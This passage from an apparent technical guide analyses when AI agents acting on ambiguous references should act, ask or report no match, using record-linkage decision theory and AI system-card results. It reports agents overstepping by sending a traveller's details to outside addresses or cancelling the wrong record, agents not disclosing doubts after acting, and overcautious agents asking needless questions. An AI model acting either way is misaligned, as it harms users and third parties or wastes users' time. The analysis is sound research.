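| Medium | Draft, prepare | Drafting a reply in the wrong thread | The user can catch the mistake before sending |
| High | Send, share, update | Sending Kumar a message meant for Chen | Kumar may read it before anyone notices |
| Critical | Delete, cancel, close | Cancelling the meeting with Kumar | The record or the booking may be gone for good |

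In the trials, the weights did not change which method looked safest. Agents that acted directly had a wrong-entity rate of 26.0 percent and a weighted score of 1.123. Agents that first filtered their tools by relevance had a rate of 24.0 percent and a score of 1.037. The average weight per mistake, which is the score divided by the rate, was about 4.3 for both. Weights matter more when agents differ in the kinds of mistakes they make. If misreading a file has a weight of 1 and misdirecting an email has a weight of 5, an agent that misdirects four emails scores worse (20) than one that misreads ten files (10).

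Such weights are judgments, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that annotators and organisations may disagree about them. Deleting a file ranks above sending an email, but an operator might reverse the two on the many systems that keep deleted files in a bin for weeks, since a sent email usually can't be recalled. Reading the wrong file does little harm when the user owns both files. In the shop, however, opening the wrong customer's profile was often the first step towards reading its contents to a stranger.

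A minor mistake can lead to a more harmful one. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested single actions, but they note that in a longer task an early error may carry over into later steps. For example, opening the wrong launch plan does little harm by itself, but an agent that then summarises the plan and emails the summary to a client does more. An agent's estimate of the harm from a wrong lookup should therefore include what it will do with the result.

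Operators can't assume that a model will treat disclosure as a serious risk. In one variant of their reservation test, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to send the details of Sophia Silva's flight to an outside email address when the agents could see both matching reservations. A wrong choice would give one traveller's plans to somebody else's contact. The 36 earlier agents went ahead in 44 percent of runs on average, compared with 20 percent for irreversible actions such as cancelling. Five of them went ahead in at least 90 percent. The tool descriptions may explain part of the gap, because the one for cancelling warned that the action was permanent, while the one for sending only stated what the tool did. The newest Claude and GPT models did not take this test.

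### What OpenAI found when it tested Operator

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) gives an early count of such mistakes. Operator, released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI ran it on 100 prompts that resembled expected uses, such as shopping and managing email. Operator made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, and a user could have reversed 8 of them within a few minutes.

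The other five mistakes were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. Operator sent an email to the wrong recipient, ordered the wrong item for a food delivery, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, and twice wrongly removed labels from emails in bulk. The email is the clearest case of acting on the wrong entity, and the food order may be another. The reminder error is a different kind of mistake but may be the most dangerous of the five. With only one misdirected email in 100 tasks, the true rate could be well under 0.1 percent or as high as 5 percent.

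OpenAI ranked actions by how much harm they could do and how easily the user could reverse them. It trained Operator to ask for confirmation before actions such as sending an email, completing a purchase or deleting a calendar event. It considered others, such as bank transfers and share purchases, so risky that Operator was to refuse even if the user wanted to go ahead.

According to OpenAI, confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90 percent. On a separate set of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92 percent of the cases that called for it (its *recall*). At that rate, confirmations can prevent at most 92 percent of the mistakes in risky actions, so a 90 percent reduction implies that users would catch nearly every mistake Operator showed them. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tasks, but the 90 percent estimate looks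 optimistic for users who approve many requests in a row.

Later models scored about the same on recall. OpenAI (2025) reported 94 percent in May for a new version of Operator, which also asked before every financial transaction in the test. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published in July, reported 91.0 percent for Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, though OpenAI considered this an underestimate. ChatGPT agent asked before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages and before every financial transaction and every change to access permissions. The same card lists 90.8 and 92.1 percent for the two versions of Operator, lower than their original scores, so differences of a point or two mean little. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card*, a third-party summary, lists three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model: 0.98 for financial confirmations, 0.99 for high-risk ones and 0.93 for general ones.

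Recall doesn't account for how much questions interrupt the user, so an agent that asked before every click would score 100 percent. It also doesn't measure what happens after the question, when the user may still approve the wrong recipient.

More recently, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measured outcomes in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, where every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to get the user's approval. The table gives the percentage of unintended outcomes. Some category rates exceed the overall rate, so each category presumably covers only some of the tasks.

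| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The confirmation policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate by more than half, but made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which was already much more careful. It worked well for transactions but poorly for leaks, which are the hardest harm to repair. Sol's unauthorised transactions fell by four fifths and its leaks by less than two fifths, while Astra's leaks did not fall. This is probably partly because a purchase has an obvious final step at which to ask, whereas data can leave through a form field or an attachment along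 the way.

These tests count many failures besides choosing the wrong record, so their rates don't show how often that particular mistake occurs. OpenAI also designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. Developers can supply their own confirmation policy for these models, so an operator can weigh the harm of a wrong action against the inconvenience of a question for the records its agent handles.

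### What a question costs

At a minimum, a question takes up the time the user needs to answer it. If "Alex Chen or Alex Kumar?" takes 15 seconds to answer, twenty such questions a day take five minutes. Each one also interrupts the user's work, and getting back to it may take longer than answering did. Suresh Babu and Indukuri counted how often agents asked but did not study how much the questions burdened users, so an operator would have to measure that burden for its own product.

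A question can do far more harm when the answer is delayed. Suppose a user asks an agent at five o'clock to cancel a hotel booking, then goes home. The agent finds two bookings and asks which one, but the user doesn't see the question until morning, after the deadline for free cancellation. If the agent had asked within a minute of the request, the user would still have been at the keyboard and could have answered in time. The harm a question can do therefore depends on when the agent asks it and on what can expire before the user replies.

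Supervision can use up the time an agent saves. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator's *watch mode* paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This made mistakes less likely to go unseen, but the user had to watch the agent handle the email they had delegated to it.

Questions also take up users' attention. If an agent with Operator's original error rate asked for confirmation once per task, about 87 of every 100 requests would be for correct actions, and only five would involve a serious mistake. Users who keep approving correct actions may stop reading the details. Trials of identity checks in hospitals offer some evidence about this risk.

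An unnecessary question can do harm even if the user answers it at once, because users who are asked often may miss more mistakes. Fixing those mistakes can take longer than answering the questions. In an invented example, one confirmation in 100 shows a mistake that would take 300 minutes to fix. Users catch 90 percent of such mistakes when the agent asks rarely, but 80 percent when it asks often. The difference adds an average of $0.1 \times 300 = 30$ minutes of repair per 100 questions, or 18 seconds per question, which is more than the 15 seconds each answer takes.

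Some models ask many unnecessary questions. Three of the earlier agents tested by Zhao and colleagues, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K2.5, acted in just 8, 23 and 44 percent of runs where only one record matched and the search displayed it. The cautionary line in the system prompt made unnecessary questions more common. With it, 16 of the 36 earlier agents acted in at most a quarter of runs where nothing was unclear. Only seven applied the line selectively, acting in at least 80 percent of those runs and much less often when the search counted a second match. OpenAI classes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" as a deceptive behaviour. It had found this behaviour in an earlier model and tested for it in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

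A question can also harm a third party, as when the shop's agents named another customer's street while asking which address was right. That disclosure should be counted as a harm of asking, just as it would be for a misdirected email.

### Whether an undo button makes asking unnecessary

If the user can reverse a mistake, acting first may seem cheaper than asking. The saving depends on whether anyone notices the mistake in time. Let $r$ be the cost of reversing a wrong action, $h$ the harm if nobody reverses it, and $d$ the probability that someone notices while reversal is still possible. Let $k$ be the harm that remains in either case, such as a disclosure. The expected cost of a wrong action is then

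$$k + d\,r + (1-d)\,h.$$

Suppose restoring a wrongly cancelled meeting takes 5 minutes, failing to restore it wastes 300 minutes, and $k$ is zero. If users notice 90 percent of such mistakes in time, the average loss is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 300 = 34.5$ minutes. If they notice only 30 percent, the average loss is 211.5 minutes, so the undo button removes less than a third of the harm. For a misdirected email, most of the harm is in $k$, so an undo button helps little once Kumar has read the message.

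The user is much more likely to notice a wrong action if the agent mentions its doubt. A report that reads "I cancelled the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" looks correct whichever reservation the agent cancelled. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would mention a second match in their final message when their actions were reversible. They gave 13 earlier agents a tool described as undoable by the user at any time, along with a second tool that restored the record. The search showed one matching reservation but gave a count of two.

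With the undo tool, 12 of the 13 agents acted in at least some runs. Mentioning the other match would have made this safe, but 11 of those 12 did so in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo tool also made some agents more likely to act than the irreversible tool did. On requests that paired a clear description with an ambiguous one, four agents acted more often, by 21 to 44 percentage points. When the only warning about further matches was in the search tool's description, the increase was 29 to 38 points for three agents.

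Some agents disclosed the ambiguity regardless of whether the user could still do anything about it. In 63 percent of the runs in which Qwen3.5-27B used the irreversible tool, it mentioned the other match after the cancellation had gone through.

The test used a rule based on record numbers and words such as "both" and "another" to decide whether an agent had told the user about its doubts, so it could miss an unusual phrasing. It did not include the newest Claude and GPT models, or a user who could read the message and press undo. The results show that an undo tool alone did not get these earlier agents to disclose their doubts, but they do not show how much harm would have followed.

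An operator can require the agent to disclose its choice instead of leaving that to the model. After moving a meeting, the agent could write, "I moved Tuesday's launch meeting with Alex Chen. There is also one on Thursday with Alex Kumar. Undo?" The user can read this when convenient, and work can continue without a reply. For a calendar entry that nobody else has seen, this may well be less trouble than a question. If the invitation has already gone to twelve people, undoing the move sends them all a second message, and asking first would probably have been less trouble.

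## Setting the thresholds for acting, asking and reporting no match

Once an agent has a calibrated probability that the user meant Alex Chen, it needs a threshold above which it writes to him without asking. An operator can set that threshold from the error rates they will tolerate, or by weighing the harm of a wrong action against the inconvenience of a question.

### Cutting the list at tolerated error rates

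Fellegi and Sunter sort every possible pattern of agreement by its likelihood ratio, then set two cutoffs in the list. The three clues used earlier to score the two Alexes give eight patterns. The table uses the same assumed values of $m$ and $u$ and shows how often each pattern occurs among matches and non-matches.

| Name | Launch team | Recent contact | Share of matches | Share of non-matches | Ratio | Decision |
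|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 45.6% | 0.02% | 2,280 | Link |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30.4% | 0.08% | 380 | Link |
| Yes | No | Yes | 11.4% | 0.18% | 63 | Possible link |
| Yes | No | No | 7.6% | 0.72% | 10.6 | Possible link |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2.4% | 1.98% | 1.2 | Possible link |
| No | Yes | No | 1.6% | 7.92% | 0.20 | Possible link |
| No | No | Yes | 0.6% | 17.82% | 0.034 | Non-link |
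| No | No | No | 0.4% | 71.28% | 0.0056 | Non-link |

The last column shows the decisions for a tolerated $\mu$ of 0.1 percent and a tolerated $\lambda$ of 1 percent. The linker accepts patterns from the top down until their shares of non-matches add up to 0.1 percent, and rejects patterns from the bottom up until their shares of matches add up to 1 percent. The four patterns in between go to review and contain 23 percent of the matches and 10.8 percent of the non-matches.

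No other rule leaves fewer pairs for review, because this one links the patterns with the highest ratios first. $\mu$ limits the share of non-matches that can be linked, and a pattern's ratio is the share of matches it links divided by the share of non-matches it links. Linking the second pattern uses 0.08 percentage points of that limit and resolves 30.4 percent of the matches. Using the same amount on the third pattern resolves only about 5 percent. So any rule that links some of the third pattern while leaving some of the second unlinked can resolve more matches within the same limit by linking more of the second and less of the third. When no such swap remains, the rule has linked as many matches as $\mu$ allows. The same argument works from the bottom of the list, where $\lambda$ limits the share of matches that can be ruled out and the non-matches are the pairs to resolve.

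Sometimes accepting every pair with a given pattern would exceed the error tolerance, while accepting none would leave some of it unused. The theorem then requires the linker to accept a random share of those pairs to hit the error rate exactly. An agent has no reason to make a random choice about an email. It can treat every pair with that pattern as a possible link and ask a few more questions.

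The rule minimises both the number of matches and the number of non-matches left for review, so it is optimal however common matches are. Fellegi and Sunter point out that the frequency of matches would matter if the aim were to minimise total errors or some general loss.

That caveat matters for an address book, where nearly every pair is a non-match. With 300 contacts, 299 are non-matches for any request. At the rates in the table, the rule would make an average of 0.3 wrong links and 0.76 correct links per request, so more than a quarter of its links would be wrong. It would also send about 32 wrong contacts to review per request. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 percent would cut that number to about 3, but only by rejecting everyone whose saved name isn't Alex. An agent therefore needs a limit on errors per request or per action, not per pair. Conformal prediction, described earlier, sets a limit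 per request.

### What a wider band of review buys

Tightening the tolerances widens the band of pairs that need review. *The promise of record linkage for assessing the uptake of health services* (Kabudula, Clark and colleagues, 2014) measured the benefit in rural South Africa. The team linked patients at a health centre to a database of 93,507 people in the surrounding villages. Fingerprints had already shown that the two records in each of 623 pairs belonged to the same person, so the team could check its results.

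Their best automatic method used a single cutoff. It found 83.63 percent of the fingerprint matches, and 95.07 percent of its links were right. The team then had two reviewers check the 5 percent of pairs just above the cutoff and the 5 percent just below it, with a third to settle disagreements. This raised the two figures to 84.27 and 96.86 percent. The number of right links rose from 521 to 525, and the number of wrong links fell from 27 to 17.

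Each reviewer took about 5 hours to review the 1,131 pairs in the 5 percent band. The team also tried bands of 10, 15 and 20 percent on each side, and none did better overall. The 20 percent band contained 3,492 pairs and took 15 hours.

Review removed more than a third of the false links but recovered only four missed matches. Many of the other missed matches probably scored far below the cutoff. Kabudula and colleagues found lower matching rates among women, some of whom may have changed their surname on marriage, and among older people, whose recorded ages may be less accurate. A record with a different surname can score so low that no reasonable review band would include it.

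Widening the band of probabilities in which an agent asks could prevent more mistakes, because the user knows the answer, but the benefit shrinks with each step away from the cutoff. When the top candidate has a 0.80 probability of being what the user meant, one question in five can prevent a mistake. At 0.98 it is one in fifty, and at 0.998 one in five hundred. How wide to make the band depends on how many questions are worth asking to prevent one mistake.

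### Thresholds from costs

The year before Fellegi and Sunter's paper appeared, Benjamin Tepping of the US Census Bureau proposed choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. His *Model for Optimum Linkage of Records* applied the idea to the subscriber lists of two large magazine publishers, which had to match each incoming order to an existing subscriber or treat it as new. Staff at one publisher estimated what each of five actions would cost if the order belonged to the existing subscriber and if it did not.

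| Action | Cost if a match | Cost if not | Cheapest when the match probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | $0.00 | $6.01 | above 0.92 |
| Link for now, and check | $0.41 | $1.13 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| Do nothing until checked | $0.77 | $0.77 | never |
| Treat as a non-link for now, and check | $0.82 | $0.41 | 0.19 to 0.64 |
| Treat as a non-link | $2.59 | $0.00 | below 0.19 |

Each boundary is the match probability at which two actions have the same expected loss. If the match probability is $p$, the expected loss is $6.01(1-p)$ for linking outright and $0.41p + 1.13(1-p)$ for linking provisionally. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.92.

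In a sample of about 10,000 orders, one group of 544 pairs had a match probability of 87.5 percent. The publisher's existing rule, which its staff had based on intuition, linked them all outright. The expected cost was $409, more than a fifth of the rule's $1,800 total. Linking them provisionally and checking would have cost $272 at the same unit costs.

Doing nothing until someone had checked was never the best option. An agent can likewise do harmless work before it has an answer, such as drafting the email to Alex Chen and then asking whether he is the right Alex.

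Tepping acknowledged that how serious an error is is often largely a matter of judgment, but argued that even rough guesses are useful. The match probability doesn't have to be exact, as long as it falls in the right range. Near a boundary, choosing the wrong side does little harm because the two actions are almost equally good.

Three decades later, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied the same reasoning to LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft Outlook. LookOut read the email a user had just opened, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing. Plotted against that probability, the expected value of each option is a straight line, and the best option is the one whose line is highest. The highest line changes at two points, which are the thresholds between doing nothing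 and asking, and between asking and acting.

These thresholds depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher probability before opening one at those times. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

For an agent that has to choose a record, let $p$ be the referent probability of the top candidate, $C_w$ the cost of acting on the wrong record and $C_q$ the cost of a question. Let $\varepsilon$ be the *residual error*, the probability that the agent still acts on the wrong record after asking, perhaps because the user misread the question. The expected costs are

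$$\text{act: } (1-p)\,C_w, \qquad \text{ask: } C_q + \varepsilon\,C_w.$$

Acting is cheaper when

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_q}{C_w} - \varepsilon.$$

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the rule is the one the engineer C. K. Chow derived for machines that recognise printed characters and can leave a doubtful one unclassified. Statisticians call this option a *reject option*.

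In the table, the penalty for asking a question is 1 and the residual error is 0.005. If a question takes the user 15 seconds, penalties of 3, 20 and 100 for a wrong action correspond to 45 seconds, 5 minutes and 25 minutes. The probability that the user meant Chen was 0.982 for "email Alex about the launch" and 0.784 for "email Alex".

| Cost of a wrong action | Action threshold | "Email Alex about the launch" | "Email Alex" |
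|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.66 | Act | Act |
| 20 | 0.945 | Act | Ask |
| 100 | 0.985 | Ask | Ask |

If the loss from a mistake is 20, acting on the longer request has an expected loss of 0.36, compared with 1.1 for asking. For the shorter request, the expected loss is 4.3 for acting and still 1.1 for asking. If the loss from a mistake is 100, the longer request falls just short of the threshold for acting, and asking is only slightly better, with an expected loss of 1.5 compared with 1.8 for acting.

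Overlapping clues can change the result. When the launch team's frequent emails meant that recent contact added no separate evidence, the probability that the user meant Chen in the longer request fell to 0.949, just above the threshold of 0.945.

A threshold of 0.945 is the lowest probability at which the agent acts. If most requests score 0.99 or more, the average error will be much lower than 5.5 percent.

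The residual error $\varepsilon$ limits how high the threshold can go. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.005, the threshold never exceeds 0.995, however high the cost of a mistake, because at that point asking is as likely to go wrong as acting. If users approve suggestions carelessly and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, the threshold for a cost of 100 drops from 0.985 to 0.96, and the agent sends the launch email without asking. A useless question isn't worth asking, but it is better to replace it with one that users answer correctly than to act without asking.

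An operator can also pick a threshold without weighing the harm of a wrong action against the burden of a question, but as Horvitz observes, any threshold implies such a weighting. With the same burden per question and the same residual error, a threshold of 0.98 implies that a wrong action is as bad as $1/(0.02 - 0.005)$, or about 67, questions. An agent that both stars messages and sends salary reviews therefore needs a different threshold for each.

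### When to report that nobody fits

LookOut could do nothing at no great cost, since its user hadn't asked for anything. A user who says "email Alex" expects a result, so the agent's third option is to report that it found nobody. Let $p_0$ be the probability of "none of these" and $C_m$ the cost of reporting no match when the right contact is there. The report has an expected cost of $(1-p_0)\,C_m$, so it is cheaper than asking when

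$$1 - p_0 < \frac{C_q + \varepsilon\,C_w}{C_m}.$$

The left side is the candidates' combined probability, which Lam and colleagues call matchability, and the right side is the lower threshold. Suppose a false report of no match has a penalty of 4, because the user has to find the contact and repeat the request, and a wrong action has a penalty of 20. The lower threshold is then $1.1/4 = 0.275$, so the agent should report no match only if the probability of "none of these" is above 0.725.

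This can lead the agent to ask even when its search finds no Alex. Suppose none of the user's 300 contacts has that name. With the scores used earlier, the contacts total about 15.2 and "none of these" scores 15.8, so $p_0$ is only 0.51. Before the name is considered, the user very probably meant someone in the address book, and that person may be listed as "A. Chen". In the newly opened account, where half of the user's correspondents are missing, "none of these" scores 300, which raises its probability to 0.95, and the agent should report that it found no Alex.

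When the user is present, the agent can combine the report with a question: "I found no Alex in your contacts. Who did you mean?" The lower threshold matters more if the agent acts on finding nobody, for example by opening a new customer account. A false report then creates a duplicate record that someone may have to merge later. If the penalty for a false report is 20 instead of 4, the agent should open the account only when $p_0$ is above 0.945.

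### Choosing one record among many

Like Fellegi and Sunter's model, Tepping's has the limitation that it can link one incoming record to several existing ones. Sadinle instead assigns losses to a single choice among all the existing records and "no match". The losses are $\lambda_R$ for leaving the choice undecided, $\lambda_{10}$ for declaring no match when there is one, $\lambda_{01}$ for linking to a record when none is right, and $\lambda_{11'}$ for linking to the wrong record when another is right.

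If $p_{\text{other}}$ is the combined probability of all the other candidates, linking to candidate $i$ has an expected cost of $\lambda_{01}\,p_0 + \lambda_{11'}\,p_{\text{other}}$. This is less than the cost of leaving the choice undecided when

$$p_i > 1 - \frac{\lambda_R}{\lambda_{01}} + \frac{\lambda_{11'} - \lambda_{01}}{\lambda_{01}}\;p_{\text{other}}.$$

The method declares no match when $p_0 > 1 - \lambda_R/\lambda_{10}$, and otherwise abstains. Sadinle proves that these decisions minimize the expected loss over a whole file if the loss for abstaining is at most half of either $\lambda_{01}$ or $\lambda_{10}$, and $\lambda_{11'}$ is at least as large as $\lambda_{01}$. Under these conditions, the method links only to records with a match probability above one half, so it never links two incoming records to the same one.

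The last term of the inequality raises the threshold when there are plausible alternatives. In tests, Sadinle set the penalties at 0.1 for abstaining, 2 for linking to the wrong record when another was right, and 1 for each of the other two errors. A candidate then needed a probability above $0.9 + p_{\text{other}}$. With these penalties, the agent would accept Chen for "email Alex about the launch", where the other contacts' combined probability is 0.011. For "email Alex", that combined probability is 0.172, which puts the threshold above 1, so the agent would have to ask.

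Sadinle assigns double the loss to choosing the wrong record when the right one exists, because in a file this mistake usually leads to a second one, with the right record left without its true match. An agent handling a single request has no second record to mismatch. If it sends an email to Kumar by mistake, Kumar reads it whether or not the intended recipient was in the address book. If the error is equally harmful in both cases, the last term disappears, leaving the action threshold derived above without the residual error.

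In other cases, the harm depends on who is mistaken for whom. If the email complains about Kumar, sending it to him when the user meant Chen is much worse than the reverse, while confusing Chen's two address book entries would do almost no harm. To estimate the expected harm of choosing a person, the agent can score the harm of each possible confusion, multiply each score by the probability that the user meant the other person, and add up the results.

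Sadinle compared his method with the Fellegi-Sunter approach on pairs of synthetic files, each with 500 records and only four fields. When just 10 percent of the people appeared in both files, many of the Fellegi-Sunter links were false. Allowing that approach to leave pairs undecided hardly helped, even with $\mu$ set at 0.0025. Sadinle's method left fewer records undecided, and a far larger share of its links were right. His decision rule was not the only reason, because his probabilities also came from a better model, which accounted for how few records had a match.

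Aleshin-Guendel and Sadinle (2021), in *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection*, extended these costs to any number of files, which may contain duplicates. They also included a cost for incomplete groups, where the method links a record to some of its true matches but misses others. An agent can make this error when it gathers everything about one customer from a contact list, a billing system and a support desk. They note that only the ratios between the costs matter, so an operator can measure them in minutes, dollars or questions and get the same decisions.

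### Margins and multiple references

Some designs also require the top candidate to be well ahead of the second. Suresh Babu and Indukuri give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and let the agent act only if the top score exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and its lead over the runner-up exceeds a margin $\delta$. Their scores don't have to sum to one, so both Alexes could score 0.97. The lead condition then stops the agent from choosing between them almost at random.

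With referent probabilities, the second condition is usually redundant. If the top candidate's probability $p_1$ is above $\tau$, the runner-up's $p_2$ is at most $1 - p_1$, so

$$p_1 - p_2 \geq 2p_1 - 1 > 2\tau - 1.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.945, the lead is always more than 0.89, so a margin rule would change a decision only if it required a larger lead. Even at 0.66, the lowest threshold in the earlier table, the lead is always more than 0.32. If a small margin often blocks an action, the designer should check whether the scores really are probabilities of competing options.

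In Suresh Babu and Indukuri's trials, the confidence gate reduced wrong-entity actions from 26.0 percent of runs to zero. It also reduced the share of tasks completed from 74.0 to 31.7 percent, because the agent deferred in the other 68.3 percent, or about 2.6 times for each wrong action prevented. If each deferral had been a question that the user answered correctly, the gate would have been worth using whenever a wrong action was more than 2.6 times as bad as a question. By this measure, it was worth using for sending emails but not for opening files. The researchers implemented the gate through prompts, without a calibrated score, so the trials don't test particular values of $\tau$ and $\delta$. They also chose tasks where confusion was likely, so an agent in everyday use would defer more often for each mistake it prevented.

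Their gate checks each reference in a request separately, so it can allow a request that is too likely to contain an error. For "send Alex the latest launch document", suppose the agent is 98 percent sure of the person and 98 percent sure of the file. If the two errors are independent, the probability that both are right is $0.98^2$, or about 0.96. When a wrong action carries a penalty of 40, the action threshold is 0.97, so each reference passes alone but the request as a whole does not. With three such references, the probability falls to 0.94. The agent should compare the threshold with the probability that all the references it is about to act on are right.

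### When a second record fits, however unlikely

Under the *look-or-ask standard* of Zhao and colleagues, which puts no price on questions or mistakes, every request rests on claims, such as the claim that only one reservation fits the name Sophia Silva. The agent may act only if it has dealt with each claim in one of three ways:

- It has *settled* the claim by looking, because the claim is true in every situation that could have produced what the agent saw.
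- It has *resolved* the claim by asking, and the user has answered in favour of the action or authorised it as it stands.
- It has *disclosed* the claim, by telling the user about the doubt while they can still undo the action.

Either of two contacts named Alex could receive an email about the launch, so more than one record fits, even if the probability that the user meant Chen is 0.982. The agent has to ask which Alex the user meant, or tell the user which one it chose in time for the user to stop it.

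Zhao and colleagues cite as a precedent an agency-law rule that depends on whether the agent should see that another meaning is possible, regardless of how probable that meaning is. On this view, an agent that lacks permission doesn't gain it by making a good guess. But the rule applies only "ordinarily", so it allows exceptions, and its drafters had human agents in mind.

The standard also has a practical advantage because it doesn't require calibrated probabilities or estimates of loss, both of which an operator may get wrong. If Chen's probability were really 0.90 instead of 0.982, and a wrong action had a loss of 20, the expected loss from acting would be 2.0 instead of 0.36, and the agent should have asked.

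With a threshold, the agent's mistakes also fall mainly on the less likely person. Among 1,000 requests like the one about the launch, about five would be meant for Kumar, and the agent would send all five to Chen. The average error rate is low, but for messages meant for Kumar it is 100 percent. In a shop, an agent could always mistake a customer who seldom orders for a namesake who orders every week.

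The case for weighing the harm of errors against the burden of questions is clearest when a second matching record is very unlikely. Suppose one customer in 1,000 shares a name and zip code with another, and the shop's tool returns only the first match. An agent that always acts will choose the wrong account about once in 2,000 requests. Even if asking removed all error, it would be worthwhile only if a wrong account did more harm than 2,000 questions, which would take over eight hours of customers' time at 15 seconds each. The look-or-ask standard requires the question every time. The two approaches disagree mostly because the tool doesn't report how many records match. If it did, the standard would require a question only for the one customer in 1,000 with a namesake. A rule that weighs harm against burden would nearly always ask in that case too, because the two accounts would be equally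 likely.

The two approaches still disagree about a second record that the agent knows of but thinks unlikely, such as Kumar's. At a probability of 0.982, asking about Chen is better than acting only if a misdirected email is worse for the user than answering $1/(0.018 - 0.005)$, or about 77, questions, which would take roughly 19 minutes. Few people would consider a misdirected salary review less harmful than that, so both approaches lead the agent to ask. They differ on a lunch invitation, where the standard looks too strict. Above 0.995, the question isn't justified however harmful a misdirected email would be, so the only reasons to ask are authority or distrust of the probabilities.

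The standard is sometimes less strict than a cost-based rule. Suppose the newly opened account contains only one Alex, and the search shows that its list is complete. Under the standard, the claim is settled and the agent may act. But half of the user's correspondents are missing from the address book, so the probability that "email Alex" refers to Chen is only about 0.47. Under a cost-based rule, the agent would ask, even for an action with a wrong-entity cost of 3.

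An agent can sometimes satisfy both approaches by telling the user which match it chose, which interrupts them less than a question would. A mail program that holds each message for a minute could show "Sending to Alex Chen, not Alex Kumar" with a button to cancel. This works only if the user is looking at the screen during that minute, so an agent working while its user is away would have to hold the message longer or ask.

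## Asking the question and using the answer

The action thresholds in the last section are based on the assumption that the agent still chooses the wrong record only 0.5 percent of the time after asking the user. The actual error rate depends on how the agent words the question and how closely the user reads it.

### A choice between names or a request for approval

If an agent told to "email Alex" is unsure which Alex the user meant, it can ask a *disambiguating question*, such as "Alex Chen or Alex Kumar?", whose answer distinguishes between the candidates. It can also ask for *confirmation*, such as "Send this to Alex Chen?", which requests approval of a choice the agent has already made.

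The choice shows the user that two people fit, which they may have forgotten when they wrote "Alex". The confirmation shows exactly what the agent is about to do, but it doesn't mention Kumar. If the user says no, the answer rules out only Chen, and the agent has to ask again. Chen's probability is 0.784, so this would happen after about one confirmation in five.

Confirmations mostly fail because users approve them out of habit. The remaining error rate is the chance that the suggestion is wrong multiplied by the chance that the user approves it anyway. Suppose users approve one wrong suggestion in ten. For "email Alex", the remaining error rate is $0.216 \times 0.1$, or about 2.2 percent, more than four times the 0.5 percent assumed earlier. For "email Alex about the launch", where the probability that the user means Chen is 0.982, it is 0.18 percent. The agent should therefore ask for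 confirmation when it is nearly certain but a mistake would be serious. If two candidates are plausible, it should ask the user to choose between them.

A question that offers a choice of names may leave out the right person. For "email Alex", there is an 8.5 percent chance that the user meant neither Chen nor Kumar. A user in a hurry may pick whichever name seems more likely or assume that the agent can't reach anyone else. Adding "or someone else?" lets the user say that neither name is right. If the agent shows two buttons and always puts the more likely name first, users may also click the first one out of habit. An open question, "Which Alex?", makes the user supply the name, but it takes longer to answer and the reply may fit more than one person.

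### Choosing which detail to ask about

A shared name can't distinguish the candidates. Suppose a travel manager phones an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and four reservations are under that name. Reading all four aloud would be slow, so the agent may ask about one detail instead. The figures below are invented.

| Reservation | Probability | Destination | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
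| A | 0.40 | Lisbon | May |
| B | 0.25 | Lisbon | June |
| C | 0.20 | Lisbon | June |
| D | 0.10 | Madrid | May |
| None of these | 0.05 | Elsewhere | Another month |

The *expected information gain* of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces the entropy $H$, the measure of spread used earlier to count plausible candidates. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the doubt between two equally likely options. If $P(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$, then

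$$\text{gain} = H(\text{before}) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(\text{after } a).$$

Before any question, the entropy is 2.04 bits. If the agent asks about the month, the user says "May" with probability 0.50, which leaves A at 0.8 and D at 0.2, or 0.72 bits. The user says "June" with probability 0.45, which leaves B at 0.56 and C at 0.44, or 0.99 bits. Any other answer shows that the user meant none of the four, which leaves 0 bits. The average remaining entropy is $0.50 \times 0.72 + 0.45 \times 0.99 = 0.81$ bits, so the question gains 1.23 bits on average.

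| Question | Gain in bits | Chance that the best guess is then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 0 | 60% |
| "Where is the flight going?" | 0.75 | 45% |
| "Which month is the flight?" | 1.23 | 30% |
| All four read out, with "none of these" | 2.04 | 0% |

Asking about the month is better than asking about the destination, because the month splits the probability almost evenly, while Lisbon alone has 85 percent of it. Neither detail is enough to act on by itself. If B leaves in the morning and C in the evening, an agent that starts with the month can finish with one more question, about the destination after "May" or the time of day after "June". This takes 1.95 questions on average, compared with 2.30 when starting with the destination. Presenting the whole list takes only one question, so on a screen, with four short entries, the agent should show the list.

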